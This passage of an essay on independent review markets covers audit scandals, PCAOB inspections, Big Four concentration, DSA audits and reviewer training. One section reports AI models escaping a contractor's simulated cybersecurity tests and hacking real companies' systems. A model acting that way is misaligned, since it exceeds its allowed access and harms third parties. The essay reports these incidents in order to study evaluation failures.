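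Inspection leaves the client paying the auditor but, like the re-measurement of pollution in the Gujarat experiment, raises the chance that somebody will notice a bad report. Inspectors can also see the auditor's working papers, which investors never see.

### BF Borgers and Wirecard

Inspection did not stop the alleged fraud at BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm that became one of the busiest auditors of American public companies. In May 2024 the SEC accused the firm of systematic fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The SEC said staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC barred both from auditing public companies.

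BF Borgers's clients had little reason to complain. Many were small companies that needed an audit to meet a legal requirement and probably chose on price, much like the New York employers that bought token audits of their hiring software. PCAOB inspectors had already reported serious deficiencies at the firm in public reports, but clients kept coming. Publishing inspection results puts pressure on an auditor only if clients or their investors want a better auditor. Otherwise somebody has to close the firm, which took years in the case of BF Borgers.

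Wirecard had much more demanding investors. It was one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index, and its auditor was EY, one of the four largest audit firms in the world. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, for several of those years EY had relied on papers from Wirecard and a trustee to show that some of the money was in a Singapore bank, instead of asking the bank directly.

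Neither the auditor nor the regulators exposed the fraud. *Financial Times* reporters and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, had questioned the accounts for years. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning short selling of Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the reporters. Here private scrutiny worked better than public oversight, but it came from the reporters and short sellers, not from the auditor Wirecard was paying.

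EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud, and it refused to sign the final set of accounts. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined it €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years. Some German clients left, but EY remained one of the four largest firms worldwide. Even a very public failure can do far less damage to a firm of that size than Andersen suffered.

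### What a deficiency means

The most widely used figure from PCAOB inspections is the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. In these audits, inspectors concluded that the auditor had signed its opinion on the company's accounts or internal controls without enough suitable evidence.

If a retailer reports $400 million of stock in ten warehouses, and the auditor counts one warehouse and takes the manager's word for the other nine, the audit is seriously deficient even if all the stock is there. The PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte says that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated, unless inspectors found that the auditor's opinion itself was wrong. If 2 percent of companies had seriously false accounts and poor audits were spread evenly among companies, 50 deficient audits would include one false set of accounts. A clean inspection does not prove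 that the accounts are true either, since an auditor can follow every required step and still be fooled by a good forgery.

The figure isn't a rate for all audits, either, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random, as Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* explains. The Center for Audit Quality speaks for the audit industry, but its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* correctly adds that results may not be comparable between firms or from year to year.

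Even so, inspectors found problems in 39 percent of all the audits they examined in 2024, and in about half of those done by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Among audits of brokerage firms, the share was 66 percent in 2025, down from over 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Auditors whom nobody suspects of fraud evidently often work without enough evidence.

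At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits found deficient fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young had 18 deficient audits out of 64 inspected in 2024 and 3 out of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The next two firms by size had much higher rates in 2025, at 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton.

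George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 percent. He puts the odds of such a large overall drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but, when he wrote, had not published one for this much larger improvement. It dated the previous year's four reports the same day but spread the dates of the new ones over nine weeks. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the PCAOB removed some of them.

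He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspections became softer, or inspectors changed which audits they picked. The poor results at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still reporting problems, but those results also fit Kramer's suspicion that the largest firms have the most influence.

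British inspections use a different scale, so their results aren't directly comparable. The Financial Reporting Council found that 67 percent of the audits it inspected at the largest firms in 2019–20 needed no more than limited improvements. By 2022–23 the share had risen to 77 percent, but almost a quarter still needed more than that.

### An inspector with an uncertain future

Public oversight depends on political support, and the PCAOB has lost some of it. House Republicans tried to abolish the board in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid*, 2025), though the Justice Department continued to defend it in court. The board's chair, Erica Williams, had to leave that July. In January 2026, the SEC appointed four of the board's five current members, including a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at Ernst & Young before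 retiring in 2019.

The SEC (2026) cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, but the SEC must still consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than the 2025 budget.

Enforcement has slowed as well. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). One year's drop may not mean much, because the 2025 penalties were still above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. A proposed rule change could last longer. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality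 Control Rules* reports that the board proposes to drop a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

Some of the work may be moving to the SEC, which is setting up its own team to pursue misconduct by auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) says this may be a sign that the SEC will become the main enforcer. That could help, because the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant has complained that audit firms drag them out for years to delay disclosure. But an enforcement team can pursue only the misconduct it knows about, and inspections are one of the main ways to find it.

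The PCAOB has done better in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the SEC accuses of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog's Future at Risk After Supreme Court's SEC Ruling* (2024) explains that the same rule could have crippled the PCAOB, which has no authority to bring its cases in federal court. Two anonymous auditors sued the board, and one also challenged its funding and the appointment of its members. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) reports that a federal district court ruled for the PCAOB on September 30, 2026. The ruling doesn't bind higher courts, so the question may come back.

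### The record that nobody sees

A list of scandals makes auditing look worse than it is. Auditors approve thousands of companies' accounts every year, and only a few of those companies become notorious. When an auditor makes a client correct a false figure before publication, nobody outside hears of it. Even a mediocre auditor may deter fraud, because a manager who expects to be asked for bank statements would have to forge them to hide it. In Minnis's study, lenders offered better terms to some audited firms, which suggests that audits have real value even when no scandal follows.

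Research also suggests that inspection improves audits. Some countries used to keep PCAOB inspectors out, even though local firms were auditing companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared these auditors with ones in countries that let the inspectors in. Auditors who could be inspected issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Other differences between the countries seem unlikely to explain this pattern.

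The absence of scandal is weaker evidence than it seems, however. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) uses Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the old accounts and none to protect Andersen. Based on the extra frauds that surfaced, the paper estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. This assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, which is roughly what Eisenberg and Macey's results suggest.

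A one-in-three chance of exposure would keep many reviewers honest, including the insurer's reviewer, for whom anything above 10 percent was enough. But exposing the client's fraud doesn't necessarily expose the auditor, who can usually say that the client lied to them too. This is often true, and when it isn't, the auditor's claim may be hard to disprove in court.

### What an audit promises

Auditors also get blamed for failing to do things they never agreed to do. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what they actually promise.

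An audit provides "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, because auditors test samples and rely on judgement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to influence someone who uses the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 percent of profit before tax, so a company with a $1 billion profit could have a $40 million error in its accounts and still get a clean opinion. The opinion does not cover whether the company is well run or its shares are a good investment.

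Audits seldom catch fraud, though many people expect them to. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10 percent of them, fewer than employees or the media did. That figure excludes frauds that auditors quietly stopped or deterred.

Unreasonable public expectations explain only part of the gap. Porter (1993) surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand and attributed 34 percent of the gap to expectations that no audit could reasonably meet. She attributed 16 percent to auditors not doing what existing standards required, and the remaining half to standards that demanded less than the public could reasonably ask for. The exact shares depend on how one scores the questionnaire. But auditors have long helped write their own standards, and fear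 of lawsuits gives them reason to limit what those standards require.

Expecting more from an outside audit than it provides is dangerous for an organisation with no checkers of its own. Many of Wirecard's investors took a famous audit firm's signed opinion as a reason to ignore the journalists who were reporting problems at the company.

### Where the discipline comes from

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) offers some of the most direct evidence on how much public oversight adds. More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left were worse, on average, than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor. All of these firms had found clients when reputation, lawsuits and peer review were the main checks on their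 work. Some may have left because of the cost of the new rules rather than fear of inspection, but reputation and liability had not driven them out.

Private pressure is probably the main thing that maintains audit quality day to day at large firms with prominent clients. An inspector may look at 64 of a firm's audits in a year, and the firm has to maintain the quality of the rest itself, mainly because a scandal would drive clients away. But this pressure depends on public institutions more than it first appears. The law makes companies publish the accounts that journalists and short sellers scrutinize, and regulators can demand the working papers that show whether an auditor was fooled or complicit. ChuoAoyama's clients left after the government suspended the firm, and Andersen collapsed under a criminal prosecution.

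The third premise is therefore weak as a claim about an unregulated market. Most auditors are probably honest most of the time, but the market that produced this record has had compulsory disclosure since the 1930s and an official inspector since 2002. Private reviewers in newer fields usually have neither, so their clients can keep an unfavourable report secret and nobody has the right to inspect the reviewers' files.

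## Why a few firms come to do most of the reviewing

A bad reputation hurts a careless reviewer only if its clients can switch to another one. The fourth premise of the market claim is that they can, because new reviewers enter the market when demand rises. Demand for financial auditing has grown greatly since the 1980s, but the number of firms that can audit a large multinational has fallen from eight to four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four.

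### How a review market narrows

A reviewer has to spend a lot of money before it has any clients. Suppose a firm that reviews banks' AI systems spends $4 million a year on specialists, secure premises and test software, however many clients it has, and another $200,000 on each review. If it charges $400,000 per review, each client contributes $200,000 towards the fixed cost, so the firm needs 20 clients to break even. A market of 50 banks has room for two such firms.

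If the market grew to 100 banks and costs stayed the same, there would be room for five review firms. But the existing firms may compete for the new clients by spending more on expertise. If keeping up then costs $8 million a year, each firm needs 40 clients, and 100 banks still support only two firms. John Sutton argued this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) about food and drink companies, which compete through advertising. If his argument applies to reviewers, rising demand doesn't guarantee that new firms will enter.

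A well-known name matters more when clients can't judge quality themselves. A finance director who hires a famous firm and gets a bad audit will probably take less blame than one who hired an unknown firm. A newcomer without a reputation therefore can't get the large clients it needs to build one. Some banks made this worse by lending only to companies that used one of the largest audit firms, until Britain and the European Union moved to ban such terms in 2014.

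The risk of lawsuits also favours large firms. A $200 million claim costs a firm with 2,000 partners $100,000 per partner, but it costs a firm with 50 partners $4 million per partner, which could bankrupt it. A small firm may turn down a large client for this reason even if it could do the work. Caps on liability, like Germany's before the Wirecard scandal, make it safer for small firms to take on large clients, but they also give every auditor less reason to be careful.

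Geographic reach also favors the largest firms. A manufacturer with subsidiaries in 60 countries wants an auditor with staff in all of them. The Big Four can offer this because each is a network of national firms that share a name and methods. A firm with offices in only 20 of those countries would have to rely on other auditors in the remaining 40, while remaining responsible for the opinion on the whole group.

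A merger helps with all of these problems, at least for the firms that merge. Two mergers in 1989 cut the eight large firms to six, and Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand combined in 1998 to leave five. Ernst & Young and KPMG also planned to merge but abandoned the plan that year. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four.

### How much of the market the Big Four have

In 2024 the Big Four audited 87 percent of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market, and earned 98 percent of the fees. These figures come from *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK. On these figures, the average FTSE 350 audit by a Big Four firm cost roughly seven times as much as one by a smaller firm, so the smaller firms are mostly auditing the smaller companies.

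The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in 2008 that the Big Four accounting firms audited 98 percent of public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Of the large companies it surveyed, 82 percent thought they had three or fewer audit firms to choose from. The Big Four still audit nearly every company in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies.

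Small companies have much more choice. The GAO found that smaller audit firms audited almost 80 percent of public companies with revenue below $100 million. The fourth premise therefore holds fairly well for small clients and fails mainly for the companies whose collapse would do the most damage.

### How four firms become one

Rules that protect independence can leave a large client with almost no choice. Suppose four firms are capable of auditing a British bank. The first has audited the bank for 20 years, the legal limit, and must step down. The second designed the bank's payment system, so it would be judging its own work. A partner at the third has just left to become the bank's finance director. Only the fourth firm remains, although by law the bank's audit committee should normally put forward at least two candidates.

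The fourth firm can now charge more, and the bank can't credibly threaten to leave if the work is poor. The bank could have avoided this by hiring someone else to design its payment system, and the FRC urges companies to plan ahead this way. But the bank would have had to turn the firm down as a consultant years before it needed an auditor.

Conflicts like these would matter much less if there were more firms. Suppose each firm other than the current auditor has a 40 percent chance of a conflict when the bank needs to switch. The table shows how often the bank would have fewer than two firms to choose from.

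| Capable firms, including the current auditor | Chance that fewer than two others are free |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 3 | 64% |

### Why regulators spare large auditors

The bottom row of the table helps explain why governments are reluctant to destroy a large auditor. After Andersen collapsed, 87 percent of the 1,085 former public clients that the GAO tracked moved to the remaining four firms, so punishing one auditor made the others more dominant. Andersen also employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

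Three years later, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that, according to prosecutors, had cost the US government at least $2.5 billion. The case was about tax advice rather than audits, but a conviction could have destroyed the whole firm. Prosecutors offered KPMG a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a criminal charge but later drop it if the accused keeps to agreed terms. KPMG paid $456 million, about a tenth of a year's US revenue, and accepted an outside monitor and limits on its tax business. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A judge dismissed the charge in January 2007.

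Prosecutors also charged individuals, most of them former KPMG partners and staff. A court dismissed most of those cases because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying its former employees' legal fees.

An auditor that expects this treatment has less to lose from a false report. The insurer's reviewer stood to lose $10 million if exposed, so a 10 percent chance of exposure was enough to make honest reporting more profitable. If regulators' reluctance cut that loss to $3 million, the chance would have to be above 33 percent.

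Regulators have milder punishments available for large firms, such as Germany's two-year ban on EY taking new listed clients. They can be much tougher on small firms such as BF Borgers, because other small firms can take over their clients.

### What Britain tried

The UK has tried harder than most countries to open up its audit market. Carillion, a construction company audited by KPMG, collapsed in January 2018 with nearly £7 billion of liabilities. In April 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority proposed that most FTSE 350 companies should have two auditors jointly responsible for the audit, at least one from outside the Big Four. It also wanted the Big Four to run their audit businesses separately from their consulting, and a regulator to monitor how companies chose their auditors.

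The government later preferred a milder version, the "managed shared audit", in which a Big Four firm audits the group and a smaller firm audits some of its subsidiaries. Either arrangement would let smaller firms learn to audit a large company without taking on the whole job. But Parliament hadn't enacted either by December 2025, when the FRC noted that it still had no specific powers over competition.

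The Big Four agreed to separate their audit businesses from the rest of their work by mid-2024. This may protect auditors from colleagues who want to keep a client happy so they can sell it consulting, but it doesn't increase the number of large firms.

Smaller firms have grown anyway. Between 2020 and 2024 their share of audits of "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, rose from 22 to 40 percent. The FRC (2025) gives some of the credit to initiatives to support them. Their share of FTSE 350 audits rose from 6 to 13 percent, though it didn't change in the last of those years. (A separate FRC (2025) count does show an increase, from 41 audits in 2023 to 48.)

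Smaller firms, however, earned only 9 percent of the fees from public interest entities in 2024, and 2 percent of those from the FTSE 350. This may be because the Big Four let go of some small or risky clients and kept the lucrative ones. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another, and no company left the Big Four in 2023. Only a few companies switch in any year, so this could change quickly, but so far the largest clients don't seem to regard smaller firms as real alternatives.

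Under a new FRC offer, smaller firms that commit to improving their quality controls may also face less formal inspection in 2026 and 2027, which gives them time to grow. This is risky because the FRC says that smaller firms' audits of these companies are still not as good as those of the largest firms.

### Whether more choice would mean better audits

Defenders of the Big Four can point to the same gap in quality. A large firm can afford specialists in valuing oil fields or complex loans, and it can lose a client without going out of business. American inspectors found far fewer deficient audits at the Big Four in 2025 than at the next two largest firms. The gap may not be permanent, since CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reports that the FRC's latest inspections found progress at firms outside the largest.

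Having few rivals can also help an auditor stand up to a client, as the evidence from New York's emissions garages suggests. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) found that companies in American cities with more competition among auditors were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found that auditors tolerated more manipulation of profits in cities where the audit market was more concentrated. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) compared 42 countries and found that companies' reported profits were more reliable where the Big Four together had a larger share of the market, but less reliable where one or two of the four dominated the others. All of these findings are correlations, and places with many auditors also differ in other ways from places with few. A few firms of similar size may well do better work than either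 many small firms or one dominant firm.

But the argument here is that clients can manage without new entrants, which doesn't support the claim that new entrants will appear. It also assumes that clients have no good reason to leave their auditor. A client with a careless auditor has a good reason, but concentration makes that auditor as hard to replace as an honest one.

### Who audits the online platforms

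A new kind of review could give new firms a chance to compete. The European Union created one in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as assessing the risks it creates for the public, so knowing about software and social media is at least as useful as knowing about accounting.

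The old firms won most of the work anyway. Of the eight social media platforms covered by the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited five (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is also large and long-established, so none of the eight chose a new specialist. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, found the audit reports repetitive and in many ways "not very ambitious".

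The auditors did find fault with their clients, though. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG, report that 18 of the 19 services audited in the first year received a qualified or adverse opinion, meaning that the auditor found at least some failures to comply. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services that have published two rounds of audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). So at least 16 services kept an auditor that had criticised them. This is good evidence that large firms can criticise a client without losing it, although a qualified opinion may rest on fairly minor failures.

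X's decision to leave FTI Consulting looks more like reviewer shopping. FTI had written a relatively critical report, with negative opinions even on matters that the European Commission was investigating. The DSA Observatory says this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry group. X may have had other reasons to leave. But when three firms do most of the reviewing, their shared view of what an audit should leave out can easily become the standard.

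### One contractor for four AI developers

Testing AI models for dangerous hacking skills is even newer, and here a new firm did enter the market. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. By 2026 the company had about 35 employees and was testing models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Demand appeared and a supplier followed, as the fourth premise predicts. But this also meant that four leading developers were relying on the same contractor when its tests went wrong.

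In 2026, models from all four developers broke into real companies' systems during tests that Irregular had meant to keep inside a simulation. The models had internet access that they shouldn't have had. Anthropic discovered the problem in July while checking 141,006 of its test runs, a review it began after OpenAI disclosed a different incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest from April.

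OpenAI and Meta disclosed their own cases in August. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's case became public in September, when Irregular confirmed that all four companies' break-ins were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

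Irregular wasn't involved in every such incident that summer. OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI separately lists a case that arose in testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blames a mistake by its staff. They gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real, little-known web address, and a few models targeted that address. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that it usually has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations for a client. It says it has fixed the fault and now has people review much more of what the models do. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it has also cut off all internet access until it has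 a better way to contain the models.

The accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents happened in three different scenarios. The Record points out that Irregular examines only one of the three. The common factor seems to have been the open internet connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic says both could have checked more carefully.

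When developers share a testing contractor, its mistakes affect all of them at once, though mistakes don't necessarily become more common. Suppose any contractor has a 5 percent chance of setting up its tests wrongly in a given year. If four developers use four separate contractors, the chance that all four have faulty tests in the same year is about 6 in a million. If they share one contractor, the chance is 5 percent. The average number of developers affected is the same in both cases. Sharing also has an advantage, because once one client found a fault, Irregular could warn the others and fix it for all of them.

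The public didn't get the same warning. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the developers disclosed their cases separately, so people took a problem at one supplier for a series of unrelated failures. Irregular says it timed its account to let its clients comment first. A reviewer with several clients may be the first to see that they share a problem, but because it depends on them for income, it has good reason to let them decide when to disclose it.

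The problem also went unnoticed for about three months, until a client with its own experts looked for it. A firm that had laid off its checkers would have had to wait for the contractor to report it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to find out later whether a faulty setup affected their tests, which requires a record of how each test was configured.

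OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The article cites a CNBC report that few organisations can do advanced hacking tests of AI models. The CNBC report names only two besides Irregular, METR and Apollo Research. The developers may have stayed because they had few alternatives, or because they reasonably judged a contractor that had just fixed a serious mistake to be safer than a new one. The market is still open to other firms. Gray Swan and others also test models before release, and OpenAI has since signed agreements with four other evaluators for a wider set of assessments.

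Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers who lack some of the necessary expertise could subcontract part of the work or form consortia. Small specialists could then enter the market more easily, because they wouldn't need to be able to do a whole review. But if every consortium hired the same specialist for the hardest tests, all of their clients would still be exposed to that specialist's mistakes.

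## Where reviewers get their expertise

A new review firm needs people who can already recognise errors, and it often hires them from the industry it reviews. The insurer's former claims assessors would be obvious recruits for the outside firm that now checks its decisions. In AI, a former OpenAI researcher founded METR, one of the best-known organisations that test AI models.

The fifth premise of the market claim is that buying expertise in this way doesn't reduce the supply of it. When 20 assessors move from the insurer to the reviewer, the profession still has 20 assessors. But if neither company hires juniors any more, nobody will replace the 20 when they retire.

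The premise therefore depends on the junior work and training through which people become experts. Financial auditing shows that reviewers can provide both themselves. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, reports that the Big Four train thousands of graduates every year, knowing that many will leave. Some of those who leave rise to senior jobs at companies that become clients, which repays part of the investment. Outsourcing work to reviewers like these could even increase the number of experts. A specialist firm like Irregular, with 35 employees, can't easily train people on that scale.

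### What people learn by doing the work

Lovett argues that people can validate AI output properly only if they have spent years doing similar work, because they build the necessary knowledge by struggling with problems and correcting their own mistakes. An assessor who has handled thousands of flood claims may see at once that a repair estimate is too low for an old house. Someone who has only approved AI estimates has much less to compare it with.

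Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Lovett cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which 80.7 percent of participants noticed errors in an AI system's recommendations but still followed bad advice. Lovett treats this as a failure of deeper knowledge. But the participants had noticed the errors, so they may instead have deferred to the machine, as Lovett also suggests.

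*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a more relevant study. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who relied on AI while learning a new code library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. That study only covered learning one library, though, so it can't show what happens over a career.

Lovett expects the pool of experts to shrink only in professions where AI takes over the tasks that beginners used to learn from, where people can't easily learn the same things outside work, and where employers share a pool of experts that none of them can keep to itself. Reviewers are clearly a shared pool, and AI is taking over junior work in fields such as code review.

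Working on the job may not be the only way to learn to review. A review firm could give trainees old files with known errors and see how many they find. Gan and Gan cite McGaghie and colleagues (2011), who found that medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But exercises may not reproduce the full variety of real cases, and trainees earn the firm nothing while they do them. Catalini and colleagues expect the loss of junior work to shrink the supply of future checkers, but they also hope that practice with AI simulations will speed up learning.

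Professional rules can also protect the supply of trained reviewers. Lovett expects expertise to decline more slowly in medicine, law and engineering, which require documented expertise and supervised practice. Financial auditors have similar requirements, but people who test AI models or audit hiring software generally don't. The newest review fields may therefore be the most exposed to the decline.

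Job numbers alone can't show whether the pipeline works. Lovett warns that juniors who use AI for everything may keep their jobs and do them quickly without learning what their seniors know. In that case a firm could hire as many graduates as before and still produce fewer experts.

### Who pays to train a reviewer

Those who think the market can supply this oversight have a good reply, which doesn't depend on anyone caring about the profession's future. If experienced reviewers become scarce, their pay will rise, say from $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Some retired reviewers will return, people in related jobs will retrain, and more students will decide that the career is worth the years it takes. A review firm that sees the shortage coming can train people early and profit when it arrives.

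American accounting offers some evidence that higher pay attracts students. The number of bachelor's degrees in accounting fell by 7.8 percent in 2021–22, after several years of smaller declines, according to the American Institute of CPAs. Employers complained of shortages, and many raised starting pay. By spring 2025, undergraduate enrolment in accounting was about 12 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Higher pay may not be the whole explanation, since several states were also making it easier to qualify.

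Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) distinguished skills useful only to the current employer from general skills useful to many. As Singh and colleagues explain, Becker argued that in a competitive market trainees pay for general skills themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn, so the firm has invested nothing that a rival could take. Lovett attributes a more pessimistic argument to Becker, the common objection that firms won't pay for training if rivals can hire away the people they train.

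Suppose a trainee reviewer does work worth $60,000 a year and costs $20,000 to supervise. The firm can pay $40,000 and break even, and the trainee accepts because the skill will raise their earnings later. If software can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's output is worth $5,000, while supervision still costs $20,000. To break even, the firm would have to charge the trainee $15,000 a year.

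Medical students pay for training of this kind, but they can get student loans and a qualification that every employer recognises. A 23-year-old who wants to learn to audit AI systems usually has neither, and can't offer a bank future earnings as security. Becker's solution, in which trainees pay for their own training, may therefore stop working just when AI makes junior work cheap. It would work better than before if AI made trainees more productive instead of replacing them.

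Employers sometimes pay for general training anyway. Acemoglu and Pischke (1998), in *Why Do Firms Train?*, argue that a firm learns how good its own trainees are, while rivals have to guess and therefore offer the good ones less than they are worth. The firm that trained them can then keep part of the gain. Suppose training costs $60,000 and makes a reviewer worth $40,000 more a year, but the firm has to raise her pay by only $20,000 to keep her. The firm gains $20,000 a year, so it recovers its money if she stays for three years and loses $20,000 if she leaves after two.

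This explanation may fit reviewing unusually well, because outsiders find it hard to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Careless reviewers benefit from that, but it could also give firms a reason to train careful ones. In Acemoglu and Pischke's model, though, an industry can settle into a pattern where people rarely change jobs and firms train them a lot, or one where people move often and firms train them little. We can't tell from the model alone which pattern a new industry will follow.

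### Slow training, uncertain demand and poaching

Even when higher pay attracts trainees, they take years to train. A student who began an accounting degree in 2025 probably won't run an audit until about 2035. By then the shortage may have become a surplus. Freeman (1976) found this pattern among American engineers. High starting salaries drew in students, who later graduated together and pushed salaries back down.

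Senior expertise is especially slow to grow. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by almost 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The list of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 32 percent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A market for review could similarly gain many people who can run tests but too few who can judge what the results mean.

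Trainees also have to guess whether anyone will need them. Suppose learning to review means earning $50,000 a year less than in another job for five years, followed by a 25-year career. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the training is worthwhile if reviewers then earn about $27,500 a year more than people in the other job. If AI has an even chance of making the skill worthless before the training ends, reviewers have to earn about $55,000 a year more. Students may therefore stay away even when experienced reviewers are scarce and well paid.

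Poaching has less predictable effects. Singh and colleagues model firms that choose how much work to pass through their staff when an AI system could do it better. Involving staff lowers output now but builds skill for later. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, their freedom to leave leads firms to involve them less. If they care a lot, and firms can't easily compete on pay, firms may compete by offering jobs that teach them more.

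This supports the market claim less than it first seems to. In the model, workers' freedom to leave can shift investment away from the least skilled and towards those already almost as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth most to them in the labour market, so beginners could still lose out. Two identical firms may also behave differently, with one building its workers' skills while the other hires from the shared pool.

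### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker gives an organisation less reason to keep its staff in practice, so skill can decline even when nobody poaches and the organisation bears all the harm from its errors. They use signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a real signal from noise. An organisation has some baseline evidence that anyone could use, worth 0.25 in their units. Its staff's skill adds K and its automated checker adds G. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors it detects is

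Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645),

where Φ is the function that converts a position on the bell curve into a probability.

The table shows how much skill three simulated organisations retain after the checker has worked for a long time, and how well they detect errors when it then fails.

| Checker | Evidence it adds (G) | Skill kept (K) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
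|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
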